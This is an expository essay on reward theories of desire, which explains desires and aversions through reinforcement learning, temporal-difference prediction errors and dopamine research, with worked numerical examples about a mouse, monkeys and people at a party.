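# Reward theories of desire: how a representation becomes a desire or an aversion

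## Desire, reward and learning signals

Philosophers of mind disagree about what a desire consists in. Suppose Marta wants to spend time with her sister, who lives two hours away by train. Three things usually come with a desire like this. She acts on it by buying a ticket and going. She feels pleasure when her sister opens the door, and a little already when the train pulls in. She also learns from success. If the early train got her there in time for a long breakfast, she will be more inclined to take it next time, whether or not she thinks about it.

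Most philosophers have explained desire in terms of action. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in their *Introduction* to the collection *The Nature of Desire*, call the view that to desire a thing is to be in a state that moves one to get it the main dogma about desire. Its chief rival holds that to desire something is to see it as good, while hedonic theories explain desire in terms of pleasure. A reward theory explains desire in terms of learning. On this view, wanting to be with one's sister is, roughly, for the thought or sight of being with her to contribute in a particular way to a certain kind of learning. Desires normally cause action and pleasure, but a creature could in principle have the desire without them.

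Timothy Schroeder proposed the theory in his 2004 book *Three Faces of Desire*. The three faces are action, pleasure and reward. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews traces the book's general outlook to Fred Dretske, who supervised Schroeder's dissertation. Dretske explained mental states by what they represent, an approach called representationalism, and Schroeder tried to extend it from perception and thought to desire and pleasure. Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder developed the theory in 2014. Pober's *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (2024) keeps the link to learning but ties desire to the reward a creature's brain expects, whereas Arpaly and Schroeder tied it to the reward the creature gets.

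### Kinds of desire

Marta's desire to be with her sister is intrinsic because she wants to be with her for its own sake. Her desire for a train ticket is instrumental because she wants the ticket as a means to something else. If a friend offered her a lift, she would stop wanting the ticket.

Suppose that Marta also wants to be at her sister's birthday dinner on Saturday. Being at the dinner is an instance of being with her sister, whereas the ticket is only a means to it. Pober follows Arpaly and Schroeder in calling this a realizer desire, which is a desire for a particular thing because it is an instance of what one intrinsically desires. Arpaly and Schroeder think that instrumental and realizer desires need no separate theory, since an intrinsic desire and some beliefs will produce them. Marta wants to be with her sister, believes that her sister will be at the dinner, and so wants to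 be at the dinner. The theory therefore aims to explain intrinsic desires, and from here on "desire" without qualification means an intrinsic desire.

The line between intrinsic and instrumental desires is less obvious than Marta's case suggests. Schroeder classes wanting food as instrumental because it comes and goes with appetite, even though it looks like a perfect example of wanting something for its own sake. On his account, a hungry person intrinsically desires that blood sugar, salt and the like stay near their set points. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found this a stretch. A hungry child who reaches for a roll surely wants the roll, and has never heard of blood sugar. The objection seems fair, at least about what "for its own sake" ordinarily means. It also shows that a theory built on learning can assign people desires they would not recognize.

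Desires can also be standing or occurrent. Marta has a standing desire to be with her sister, which persists while Marta is asleep and would persist under a general anaesthetic. When she thinks of the trip on Friday evening and starts to pack, the desire becomes occurrent for those minutes, meaning active in her mind and able to move her to act. Schroeder's theory is about standing desires. A brief burst of brain activity therefore cannot be the desire, however closely the two go together, because the burst lasts a fraction of a second and the desire may last for decades.

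### Reward, value and the prediction error

The learning in question is reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from the results of one's actions. The name also refers to the branch of computer science that studies the problem of learning this way and the algorithms that solve it. Haas defines the basic terms in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind. An agent, which may be an animal or a program, acts in an environment. At any moment the agent is in some state, such as a particular corner of a maze, and picks an action, such as turning left, which leads to a new state. A policy determines which action the agent takes in each state.

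Two further quantities, reward and value, are central here and easily confused. The reward function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is immediately. The value function estimates the total reward still to come from each state, assuming that the agent follows its policy. Haas illustrates the difference with coffee. Drinking the coffee may be rewarding, and grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but grinding has a high value because it is a step towards drinking the coffee.

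In reward theories of desire, a reward is an outcome whose representation tends to contribute to a positive learning signal. A learning signal is an internal signal that strengthens or weakens the connections that were just active. In everyday speech, a reward is something earned, or at least given by someone. A reward in the technical sense, such as a smile from a stranger, need not be earned or even pleasant.

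How does an agent come by good estimates of value? Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, give the standard derivation. The value of a moment is the expected sum of present and future rewards, with later ones scaled down:

V(t) = E[r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …]

Here r is the reward at each step, E means the average to be expected, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine tenths of the same reward now. To check an estimate of V against the facts, an agent would have to wait until every one of those rewards had arrived, and remember all the while which estimate it was checking. The sum has a convenient feature, though. Everything after the first term is just the value of the next moment, multiplied by γ. So if the estimates are right, the value of a state s equals, on average, the reward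 that comes next plus γ times the value of the following state s′. Any gap between the two sides is an error, and the agent can compute it at once:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The reward prediction error, δ, is the reward received, plus the reward now expected, minus the reward expected before. When δ is positive, things have gone better than expected. When it is negative, they have gone worse, and when it is zero, the estimate stays the same. The agent adds α × δ to its old estimate, V(s), which moves it a fraction α, called the learning rate, of the way towards the new one.

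Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced this method, temporal-difference learning, in the early 1980s. Haas uses an example of Sutton's to show the method's advantage, which is that it can correct a prediction before the outcome is known. On Monday a forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance of rain on Saturday. If the chance has dropped to 60 per cent by Tuesday, she already has reason to think that Monday's figure was too high, and can lower it without waiting for Saturday.

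The same method helps an agent identify which of its actions was a mistake. A rat that takes a wrong turn in a maze may not reach the dead end until many steps later, after it has done other things. But suppose it has already learned a value of 0.8 for the junction and 0.2 for the bad corridor. If γ is 1 and the rat finds no food as it enters the corridor, the error is 0 + 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and it occurs at the step where the rat made the mistake. Schultz and colleagues point out that the rat could then follow a simple rule of repeating actions that come with positive errors and avoiding those that come with negative ones.

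Psychologists had their own reasons for thinking that error drives learning. In one kind of experiment, a rat first learns that a light means food. The light is then presented together with a sound, and food follows the pair every time. The rat's behaviour shows that it does not learn that the sound means food. This effect, known as blocking, is hard to explain if animals simply link whatever occurs together. It would be expected if they learn only from surprises, because the light already fully predicts the food, leaving no error from which to learn about the sound.

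### A sound and a piece of cheese

In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) describes a mouse that hears a sound and then gets a piece of cheese, which has a reward of 1. In his version, the mouse corrects its estimate by the whole error, so it learns everything in a single trial. The version here uses a learning rate of 0.5 to make the process easier to follow. The discount factor γ is 1, so delay does not reduce the value of the reward. The value of the time before the sound stays at 0, because nothing in the mouse's surroundings predicts when the sound will come. The value of the time after the cheese is also 0.

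On the first trial the sound has a value of 0. When the cheese arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Half of that error is added to the sound's value, which rises to 0.5. On the second trial the mouse in effect half expects the cheese, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the sound's value rises to 0.75. On the third trial the error is 0.25 and the value rises to 0.875.

There is also an error when the sound starts, as the mouse goes from a state with a value of 0 to a state with whatever value the sound has gained so far. No cheese has arrived yet, so r is 0 and the error is the sound's current value.

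| Trial | Error at the sound | Error at the cheese | Value of the sound afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

In every row the two errors add up to 1. The cheese is worth as much on the third trial as on the first, but the learning signal shifts from the cheese to the sound, and after enough trials nearly all of it comes at the sound. If the experimenter plays the sound on the fourth trial but withholds the cheese, the error when the cheese was due is 0 + 0 − 0.875 = −0.875, and the value of the sound drops to about 0.44.

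The sound has become a predictive cue, which means that it affects the learning signal because it is associated with a later reward. Its reward, as opposed to its value, is still 0. The mouse does not have an instrumental desire for the sound, because the sound is only a sign that cheese is coming, not a means to it in the way that grinding beans is a means to coffee. Pober makes the same point about cues in general, saying that a cue indicates that there is something the animal wants, whether for its own sake or as a means.

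### Recordings from monkeys

This work on programs became more relevant to a theory of human desire when the neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz and various colleagues in Fribourg made a series of recordings from dopamine neurons. These midbrain cells send dopamine to regions involved in motivation and action, such as the striatum and the frontal cortex.

Schultz, Apicella and Ljungberg (1993), in *Responses of Monkey Dopamine Neurons to Reward and Conditioned Stimuli*, trained two macaques on three versions of a task, one after another. Each monkey rested one hand on a key, facing two levers. An instruction light above one lever showed which to touch, and a trigger light showed when to reach. Half a second after touching the correct lever, the monkey got a drop of apple juice. In the first and easiest version, the two lights came on together. In the second, the trigger light came on exactly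 one second after the instruction light. In the third and hardest, the interval varied between 2.5 and 3.5 seconds, and the instruction light had gone out before the trigger light came on, so the monkey had to remember which lever to touch.

While the monkeys were still learning, 19 of 76 neurons (25 per cent) fired a short burst when the juice came. Once the monkeys had mastered a task, only 14 of 163 did (9 per cent). In the neurons that responded, firing rose from about 4.5 impulses a second to an average of 15. When a monkey touched the wrong lever and got nothing, firing fell by an average of 59 per cent at the time when juice would have come. This happened in all nine of the juice-responsive neurons for which there were enough such trials. No light or noise marked that moment, and the last event was the touch on the lever half a second earlier.

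These are two of the three effects in the mouse example: a signal at the reward that fades with learning, and a dip when an expected reward fails to appear. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the 76 neurons and the 163 were different cells. The midbrain region A10, where responses to juice during learning were most common, supplied 25 per cent of the learning-phase sample but 12 per cent of the other. That probably does not account for the drop. After learning, the A10 cells responded to juice no more than the others did, so their responses must have fallen too.

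The remaining effect, the shift of the dopamine response to the cue, is harder to see in this experiment, because 58 per cent of neurons already responded to the instruction light during learning, and the share fell to 44 per cent afterwards. The monkeys had learned in an earlier study to reach for a single lever when a light came on, so they associated such lights with juice from the start. The shift is clearer in a simpler task that Schultz and colleagues describe in their 1997 review, in which an untrained monkey has to touch a lever after a small light appears. At first, most dopamine neurons fire just after the juice arrives. After several days of training, the monkey reaches as soon as the light comes on, and the neurons fire at the light instead of the juice. If the juice fails to come, firing drops below its resting rate at the time the juice was due.

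The review puts the share of responding neurons at 55 to 80 per cent, far above the 25 per cent found in 1993. What the 1993 monkeys already knew may help explain the difference, since a juice drop that a monkey partly expects should produce a weaker signal. In *Importance of Unpredictability for Reward Responses in Primate Dopamine Neurons*, Mirenowicz and Schultz (1994) gave two monkeys drops of liquid outside any task and without warning, and about three quarters of the neurons responded.

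Another result from the 1993 experiment fits the formula rather well, though the paper did not present it that way. When the trigger light followed the instruction light by exactly one second, 17 of 35 neurons responded to the instruction and only 3 to the trigger. When the interval varied, 36 of 73 responded to the trigger. The trigger meant juice in both versions, but when the interval was fixed, the monkey could tell to the second when the trigger would come, so its arrival gave no new information.

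Schultz, Apicella and Ljungberg thought the neurons they recorded were involved in attention and motivation, and denied that the cells encoded any expectation of reward. The theorists Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski made the link to temporal-difference learning. They published it in 1996, after seven rejections by Montague's count, according to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, and the 1997 review made it famous. They proposed that a dopamine neuron's firing rate equals its resting rate plus the error δ. A firing rate cannot be negative, so the neuron can signal a negative error only by firing below its resting rate.

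The basic formula could not capture the timing of the dip, because a single value for a light cannot represent whether juice is due one second later or three. Schultz and colleagues therefore treated the light as a row of signals, one for each time step since it came on, and gave each signal its own adjustable weight. They then simulated trials with cues at steps 10 and 20 and a reward at step 60. Over repeated trials, the error moved from the reward to the earliest cue, and omitting the reward on one trial produced a sharp negative error at step 60. They used the row of signals for convenience and acknowledged that virtually nothing was known about how a brain keeps track of such intervals. Neuroscientists still dispute whether dopamine neurons compute a prediction error.

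Even on the most favourable reading, these neurons carry very little information. They respond in much the same way to a morsel of apple and a drop of juice. Schultz and colleagues note that an animal guided only by this signal might learn to approach food when it is thirsty. Someone who could read only the learning signal would know that things had gone better than expected, but not whether the animal wanted apple or juice. If desires involve this system, the representations that feed the signal must determine what is desired.

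## How a representation becomes a desire

Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (p. 131) defines having an intrinsic desire that P as using "the capacity to perceptually or cognitively represent that P" to "constitute P as a reward". P can be any state of affairs, such as Marta's being with her sister. Vlaovic quotes this definition and explains its terms in *Utility Comparisons Naturalized* (2006), a master's thesis that Schroeder supervised. Arpaly and Schroeder's shorter version in *In Praise of Desire* (2014, p. 127) leaves out the capacity to represent P and equates desiring P with constituting P as a reward.

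According to Schroeder (2004, p. 66), an event is a reward for a creature if representations of the event tend to contribute to a reinforcement signal, or learning signal. A creature therefore desires that P if it has a capacity to represent that P, and this capacity feeds into its reward system in such a way that representing P tends to contribute to a positive learning signal. The creature does not use this capacity on purpose, and constituting P as a reward is not the same as judging that P is good.

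Schroeder can define desire in terms of reward without circularity because learning theory describes the reward signal without mentioning desire. The definition would be circular if "reward" had its everyday meaning of something the recipient wants. A review of the 2014 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the reward system as the one that causes us to form intrinsic desires for things we find rewarding. That may be true of the system, but it cannot be part of a definition of desire because it already mentions desire.

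### Juan learns to dance

Arpaly and Schroeder illustrate the definition on page 131 of their book, in a passage Pober quotes. Juan, an inexperienced dancer, has a more experienced partner. He sees his partner approach and takes a matching step back. His partner smiles, and the dance goes on smoothly. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, the smile, or whatever it signifies, was a reward for him.

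Juan needs a representational capacity for this, a lasting ability to perceive or think that something is so. His ability to see that someone is smiling persists when nobody is smiling, and he exercises it when his partner smiles. On page 134 of his 2004 book, Schroeder requires only that a representation have content, belong to perception or thought, and be able to send output to the reward system. He does not commit to a theory of how representations get their content. Representations need not be conscious, since he includes the activity by which the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, tracks blood sugar and body temperature.

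A representation of a smile should count as a reward only if Juan represents the smile as happening. Otherwise, the thought that his partner will not smile would count too, since it also contains a representation of a smile. Tan, in *Can machines have desires?*, includes this condition by speaking of an agent who represents P as obtaining, whether or not P does obtain. If Juan mistakes a grimace for a smile, he gets the same signal and learns the same lesson, because learning depends on how a creature represents the world. His desire is still unsatisfied, because his partner has not smiled.

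Vlaovic explains Schroeder's account of how a sight or a thought leads to a learning signal in the human brain, using the example of Khan, who desires the abolition of the death penalty in the United States for its own sake. Before she hears any news, her nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, has predicted some amount of reward, x. When she learns that abolition has passed, her cortex represents the fact. The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, then classes it as rewarding to some degree, y. The nucleus accumbens computes y − x, and the dopamine neurons of the midbrain send the result to much of the rest of the brain.

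The orbitofrontal cortex matters in this account because it lets things as different as a taste, a picture and a sum of money affect the same dopamine neurons. In *Three Faces of Desire*, a review of the book, Behme repeats a restatement of the account in which this region comes after the dopamine release and only registers the result. That order is wrong, because it would allow a representation to reach the dopamine neurons without anything having classed it as rewarding. The definition does not depend on the anatomy, however, since Schroeder allows that a system built from quite different units, even inorganic ones, could learn in the required way.

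In a passage quoted in Atheist Ethicist's *The Reward System Theory of Desire* (2018), a blog post on their 2014 book, Arpaly and Schroeder say that when one mental state causes another, the signal that follows changes how likely the first is to cause the second in future. A positive signal makes it more likely, a negative signal makes it less likely, and a neutral signal has no effect. Juan stepped back because he saw his partner approaching. After the smile, the same sight will be a little more likely to make him step back.

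The blogger takes Arpaly and Schroeder to equate Juan's desire with the first of these mental states, his view of his partner approaching, and objects that it should be the second. But in their theory, the learning joins the approach and the step, while the desire involves the representation that sets off the learning, which is Juan's perception of the smile or of what it signifies.

The connection that changes need not lead to an action. Tan describes an experiment by Bao, Chan and Merzenich (2001), who played rats a tone of a certain frequency and then stimulated the midbrain regions that release dopamine. The rats did not have to do anything, but their auditory cortex reorganized to process that frequency better. When the experimenters blocked the dopamine receptors there, this change did not occur. The experiment shows what the dopamine signal can do, but not what normally triggers it,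 because the experimenters produced it with an electrode and no representation of a reward was involved.

Tan also points out that the signal makes learning possible but doesn't guarantee it. This matters for someone like Juan's teacher, whose steps may be so well practised that no signal could improve them. If a desire required actual learning, she would stop wanting to dance well once she had nothing left to learn. Schroeder's definition of desire requires only a contribution to the signal.

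### What lasts between signals

Juan still wants approval while he is asleep. The connection between his capacity to represent approval and his reward system lasts through the night. Schroeder says on page 134 of the 2004 book that to desire something is to be organized so that representations of it will contribute to reward signals if they occur.

Pober compares the arrangement to a light bulb with a switch. A representation flips the switch, the learning signal is the light, and the desire is the bulb, which is there even when the light is off. Vlaovic calls the desire a disposition, but Pober says it is a way in which the parts of the reward system fit together, which he distinguishes from a disposition. A wine glass, for example, is disposed to break because of how its material is structured, and Pober identifies the desire with something like the structure. Either description works for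 most purposes, though Pober's makes it easier to see how a desire can be fully real while a person sleeps.

Some philosophers would say that such an arrangement only produces desires, and that the desires themselves are the episodes of wanting. Schroeder replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) with the example of Nora, who notices a new tin of tea in her boyfriend's kitchen. On his account, she notices it because she already had a standing desire to know what tea was available to her. Whatever explains her noticing must have been there before she saw the tin. An opponent can accept this but refuse to call the earlier state a desire. Schroeder can then answer only that his way of speaking is closer to how people ordinarily think, which seems right but is a modest point about words.

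The view also has some odd consequences. According to the review of the 2004 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schroeder begins with how different appetite and aversion feel but ends up denying that desires are ever conscious. Vlaovic reports that Schroeder also denies that any intrinsic desires are fleeting. On this view, if a woman on her way to work suddenly wants to jump in a puddle, her desire must serve an older one, perhaps for fun. That is plausible in this case, but it is harder to believe that every whim serves an older desire.

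### Approval in the rain

The definition requires that a representation *contribute* to the learning signal, and some arithmetic shows why. Suppose that Ruth is playing a new song to her friend Tom at a party in a garden. She expects a reward of 0.6. Tom loves the song, and his approval contributes +1 to the reward she receives. It also starts to rain, which contributes −0.4, because she hates getting wet. Nothing further is in prospect, so the prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected:

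δ = (1 − 0.4) − 0.6 = 0

Ruth gets what she wanted from Tom, and there is no positive learning signal. If the theory required one every time a desire was satisfied, it would follow that she did not want his approval. But consider what would have happened if Tom had shrugged:

δ = −0.4 − 0.6 = −1

His approval raised the error from −1 to 0. It contributed as much to the calculation as it would have on a day when she expected nothing and the error was large and positive.

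The example also works without the rain. Suppose the weather is fine and Tom has loved every song Ruth has played him, so she expects a reward of 1 and gets it. The error is 1 − 1 = 0, and it will be 0 again next week. A satisfaction that she fully expects produces no positive signal. Many of the things people want most are fully expected, such as the company of a husband who comes home every evening. Vlaovic describes a reward as something whose representation tends to result in the production of a signal. This is too strong, because in a happy marriage the signal may hardly ever occur. Schroeder's "tend to contribute" avoids the problem if a contribution is understood as the difference the representation makes to the result, whatever that result is.

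The same calculation determines how to measure the strength of a desire. Schroeder (2004, 138–39) equated strength with the desire's relative power to change neural connections. Vlaovic infers that one could in principle read it from the size of the signal when a person represents what she wants. Ruth's case shows that this will not work as it stands. If it rains and Tom approves, the error is +0.4 when she expected 0.2, zero when she expected 0.6, and −0.3 when she expected 0.9. Yet she wants his approval equally in all three cases, and the difference his approval makes is always 1.

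Arpaly and Schroeder's 2014 wording, which Atheist Ethicist quotes, is better in this respect. They say that a desire is strong when representing its content contributes heavily to the calculation of the overall signal. To measure Ruth's desire, an experimenter would therefore have to compare the signal with Tom's approval to the signal without it, while keeping her expectations fixed. This comparison assumes that the contributions are added together, as they are in Pober's description of the reward system. If Tom's approval meant less to Ruth when she was wet, there would be no single number for how much she wanted it.

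An advantage of measuring strength this way is that it need not rise and fall with behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who cares about a child called Cecilia. He is more inclined to do things for her when he is wide awake than when he is sleepy, but it would be strange to conclude that he cares about her less when he is sleepy. The thought of a dog biting her also upsets him far more than the thought of her catching chickenpox, even if he thinks the two would harm her about equally. Schroeder suggests that chickenpox upsets him less because people expect children to get it. This fits the arithmetic rather well. If feelings normally follow the learning signal, as Schroeder believes, a harm that someone partly expects should upset him less when it comes, even though he is just as much against it.

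### Cues and gloomy forecasts

Arpaly and Schroeder also give a looser version of their theory, which Atheist Ethicist quotes. In this version, a person desires P if her reward system's response to representations of P "directly increases the chance of a positive reward learning signal being generated". This handles Ruth's case if the chance is measured over many situations. When it rains and she expects 0.6, Tom's approval raises the error only from −1 to 0, but when she expects 0.2, it raises the error from −0.6 to +0.4. Over a range of expectations, his approval makes positive signals more common.

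Things that nobody wants can also raise the chance of a positive signal. The mouse that learned to associate a sound with cheese wants only the cheese, but after three trials the sound has a value of 0.875, so hearing it produces an error of +0.875. Schroeder's short formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia, that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, has the same problem. Pober notes that a cue can indicate another cue. If a light now regularly comes on before the sound, the error at the sound will give value to the light, so the sound drives learning by itself, before any cheese arrives.

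Lowering the expected reward is another way to raise the chance of a positive signal. Suppose that before Ruth plays, a friend warns her that Tom is in a foul mood, and the reward she expects drops from 0.6 to 0.2. Tom then loves the song and it rains, as before. The error is now 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4, whereas without the warning it would have been 0. Representing Tom as being in a foul mood has therefore led to a positive signal, but that is no reason to think Ruth wants him to be in a foul mood.

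The word "directly" does not rule out the sound if it means that few steps separate the representation from the signal. The monkeys' dopamine neurons responded to a light as promptly as they had to juice, and the path to those neurons may be no longer from the light than from the juice.

According to the review of the 2004 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schroeder adds a more useful requirement that a representation belongs to an intrinsic desire only if it can go on sending reward signals "independently of their continued association with representations of other objects". The sound fails this test. If the experimenter keeps playing it but stops providing cheese, its value halves each time, falling from 0.875 to about 0.03 after five trials. The cheese passes because it would be just as rewarding if no sound ever came before it. Since the requirement only rules out dependence on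 a "continued" association, something that became rewarding through a past association can still pass if it no longer depends on one.

The requirement also excludes the warning about Tom's mood. Suppose that friends give Ruth the same warning before every party, and each party turns out as well as this one did. With a learning rate of 0.5, the reward she expects after a warning rises from 0.2 to 0.4, then to 0.5 and 0.55, so the surprise at the end shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2 to 0.1. The warning could raise the later signal only as long as it was associated with bad outcomes.

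But the requirement only works for expectations that experience can correct. Imagine a creature in which the sight of storm clouds always lowers the expected reward by 0.4, and no number of good outcomes can change this. Whenever it sees clouds and the day goes as usual, it gets a positive error of 0.4 at the end. This effect does not depend on any association, so by Schroeder's requirement the creature would seem to desire clouds. Similarly, a sound might have a fixed value of 0.875, which it would always keep even if nothing good ever followed it.

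These cases need a stricter reading of "directly", and the formula for the prediction error suggests one. Consider all the errors from the start of an episode to its end, with γ at 1. The value of each moment between the start and the end appears twice in the sum, once with a plus sign as the new expectation and once with a minus sign as the old one. These values cancel out. If there is nothing left to expect at the end, the result is

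sum of errors = total reward received − reward expected at the start

A representation that only changes expectations cannot alter this sum. When Ruth was warned, the error was 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and when the party went well it was +0.4. These add up to 0, as they would have if nobody had warned her. The clouds also produce −0.4 and then +0.4. If a sound keeps its value of 0.875 but no cheese follows, the error is +0.875 when the sound starts and −0.875 when the cheese doesn't come. Tom's approval, by contrast, adds 1 to the sum.

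One could say that P contributes directly if representing P changes the reward received while the other rewards stay the same. We need the last condition because grinding coffee beans also leads to more reward, but only through the coffee. On this reading, the definition excludes predictive cues and pessimistic forecasts, including those that experience cannot correct. If the discount factor γ is less than 1, the test still works as long as one discounts later errors at the same rate as later rewards.

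The drawback is that the definition now depends on a distinction between received and expected reward that the learning signal does not show. The reviewer of the 2004 book points out that dopamine activity mixes unpredicted present reward with newly predicted future reward. An error of +0.875 is the same whether it comes from a piece of cheese or from a sound that predicts one. If a creature had a learning signal but did not compute the two quantities separately, there might be no fact about which of its representations contributed directly. The stricter reading also counts only received reward, and Pober disagrees with Arpaly and Schroeder on this point.

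### What a desire is for

Schroeder (2004, p. 133) says that desires get their content from the same representational capacities as perceptions and beliefs. A creature can therefore desire anything it can perceive or believe to be so, and nothing else. Khan can want the death penalty abolished because she can think about laws. A mouse cannot think about laws, so it cannot have this desire, however its reward system works.

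It may still be hard to tell which representation contributes to the learning signal. Nora, for example, would like some tea. The Stanford Encyclopedia article raises the question of whether having a cup without drinking it would satisfy her desire, and whether she would need to have it soon or could have it on any day of her life. Presumably she wants to drink some tea in the near future. On the reward theory, this is the right answer because drinking the tea contributes directly to the reward she receives, whereas the sight of a full cup only predicts it. If people kept bringing her cups of tea and taking them away before she could drink, the sight of one would soon stop producing a positive signal.

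Applied strictly, however, this method may take the content of a desire further and further from anything the person would recognize. Pober cites the neuroscientist Roy Wise on bananas, whose yellow skin comes to predict reward once an animal has associated it with the fruit's taste and the effects of eating it. The skin is a cue, and if a sweet taste would stop being rewarding to an animal that never got any nourishment from it, then the taste is a cue too, and the animal intrinsically desires some change in its blood. Schroeder argued that the hungry child doesn't want the roll for its own sake, since appetite comes and goes, but the definition would then lead to the same verdict. In that case, the requirement that rules out predictive cues also makes the theory less plausible as an account of hunger. If a taste stays rewarding without any nourishment, however, there is no need to look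 beyond the taste.

Juan's case is unresolved in the same way. Arpaly and Schroeder say that his reward might be the smile or what the smile signifies. Pober thinks that Juan probably has a realizer desire for the smile and an intrinsic desire for his partner's approval. That would be right if smiling at him is a way of approving of him. If the smile is only evidence of approval, it is a predictive cue, and he need not want it at all. To test this, he could dance all evening with someone who smiles at every step, even when he dances badly. If her smiles gradually stopped producing a signal in his reward system, he wanted approval, but if they kept producing one even though he knew that they meant nothing, he wanted to be smiled at. Juan might not be able to predict the result, because he cannot observe the connection between what he perceives and his reward system.

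## How a representation becomes an aversion

Juan's partner may also wince. If Juan sees this and his brain responds by weakening the connection that led to his last step, the wince, or whatever it signifies, was a punishment for him. Schroeder, as quoted by Vlaovic, defines being averse to P as using one's capacity to perceive or think that P "to constitute P as a punishment". A punishment in this technical sense is an outcome whose representation tends to contribute to a punishment signal, which causes the opposite kind of learning from that caused by a reward signal. Nobody has to impose the punishment, and Juan need not have done anything wrong.

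Much of the account of desire also applies to aversion. An aversion persists during sleep, and a representation only has to contribute to a signal to become an aversion. Pober notes that Arpaly and Schroeder place aversions in a punishment system that runs in parallel with the reward system. He intends his revised theory to cover both desires and aversions.

### Dread and disappointment

A simpler theory would do without aversions and say that someone averse to P desires that not-P. Descartes held this view because he thought that anyone who seeks riches necessarily avoids poverty. Ayars (2024), in *Attraction, Aversion, and Meaning in Life*, quotes him and a recent sceptic, Wayne Sumner, who points out that someone who wants a dry afternoon and someone averse to rain hope for the same weather.

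Ayars replies with the example of two people who each cross the room at a party to talk to a stranger. One feels drawn to the stranger, and the other is afraid of seeming antisocial. A preference for talking over not talking explains what they both do, but leaves out the difference in their motives. Ayars thinks this difference matters a great deal over a lifetime. A professor who teaches only to avoid losing her job, and marks essays only to avoid angry students, may escape everything she dreads and still wonder what the point was.

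Schroeder distinguishes desires from aversions by the feelings they make possible. A desire can lead to joy or disappointment, and an aversion to relief or anxiety. In Vlaovic's example, Smith desires that a Republican not win an election, while Jones is averse to a Republican's being in office. If the Republican wins, Smith is disappointed and Jones is anxious. Vlaovic is unsure how sharply people ordinarily make this distinction, and most people who dislike a candidate would probably feel some disappointment and some anxiety if that candidate won.

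The definition distinguishes aversion from desire without mentioning feelings. Smith's representation that the Republican has lost contributes to a reward signal, while Jones's representation that the Republican has won contributes to a punishment signal. These representations require different capacities, and a creature might have only one of them. For example, a mouse that can feel a shock but cannot represent the absence of one could be averse to shocks but could not desire their absence.

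Aversion also differs from merely not wanting something. In *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires*, Pallies loathes the idea of being covered in ants, whereas an indifferent person would not care either way. He adds that he isn't strongly attracted to being free of ants, since he takes it for granted and isn't particularly excited about it. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because someone who strongly desired to be free of ants would normally take it for granted too, and a fully expected reward produces no prediction error and presumably little excitement. A better test would be how Pallies would feel if he were certain that a bucket of ants was about to land on him and it missed. If he felt great relief but no delight, that would support his view.

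### The same errors from different outcomes

A negative reward prediction error is not enough to explain aversion. If a punishment were any outcome that made the error negative, the absence of an expected reward would count as a punishment, but missing out on something one wants is different from getting something one dreads.

Suppose Ruth and her friend Dan each play Tom a new song every week, and Tom is as likely to love a song as to shrug at it. Ruth desires his approval, so approval is worth 1 to her and a shrug is worth 0. Dan has no desire for approval but is averse to a shrug, so approval is worth 0 to him and a shrug is worth −1. After enough weeks, each expects the average value of the two outcomes.

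| | Reward if Tom approves | Reward if Tom shrugs | Expected reward | Error if Tom approves | Error if Tom shrugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Dan | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The errors are the same, so someone who recorded only the learning signals when Tom reacts could not tell which of the two has the desire and which has the aversion. Comparing approval with a shrug does not help either, because the difference in reward is 1 for both.

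Ruth and Dan do differ earlier in the evening. If each of them expects a reward of 0 until Tom sits down to listen, the error at that moment is +0.5 for Ruth and −0.5 for Dan. But this difference depends on the neutral stretch that came before. Suppose that we add the same amount, c, to the reward at every moment of Ruth's life, including the neutral ones. Every value then changes by c + γc + γ²c + …, which equals c/(1 − γ) if γ is less than 1. Once she has learned the new values, the error is

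r + c + γ[V(s′) + c/(1 − γ)] − [V(s) + c/(1 − γ)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The terms in c cancel, leaving the original error. If γ is 0.9 and c is −1, every value is 10 lower, but the learning signal is unchanged at every moment. Once expectations have settled, a single signal shows whether things are going better or worse than expected, but not whether they are good or bad.

### A second signal or a zero point

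One remedy is to add a second signal, as Arpaly and Schroeder do. Suppose the reward and punishment systems each compare what they receive with what was expected. Ruth's reward system produces the errors in the table, and her punishment system produces none. Dan's reward system produces none, and his expected punishment is 0.5 units. A shrug brings 1 unit of punishment, so the error is +0.5. Approval brings none, so the error is −0.5, which would correspond to relief.

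Daw, Kakade and Dayan (2002), in *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine*, propose a model in which the total error is the dopamine signal minus the serotonin signal. If dopamine carries the reward error and serotonin the punishment error, Tom's approval gives Ruth 0.5 − 0 and Dan 0 − (−0.5). Both totals are +0.5, but Ruth's comes from the dopamine signal and Dan's from the serotonin signal.

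Having two signals also allows for ambivalence. A woman may want a promotion and also dread it. If the promotion adds 2 to a single total for its appeal and subtracts 2 for what she dreads about it, the total is the same as if she didn't care, whereas separate systems would register both. In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) defends a similar division for valence, the pleasant or unpleasant aspect of desires, emotions and moods. He denies that positive and negative valence lie on one dimension around a midpoint, because largely distinct brain networks process them. He adds that people can still weigh one against the other, as the woman must when she decides whether to accept the promotion.

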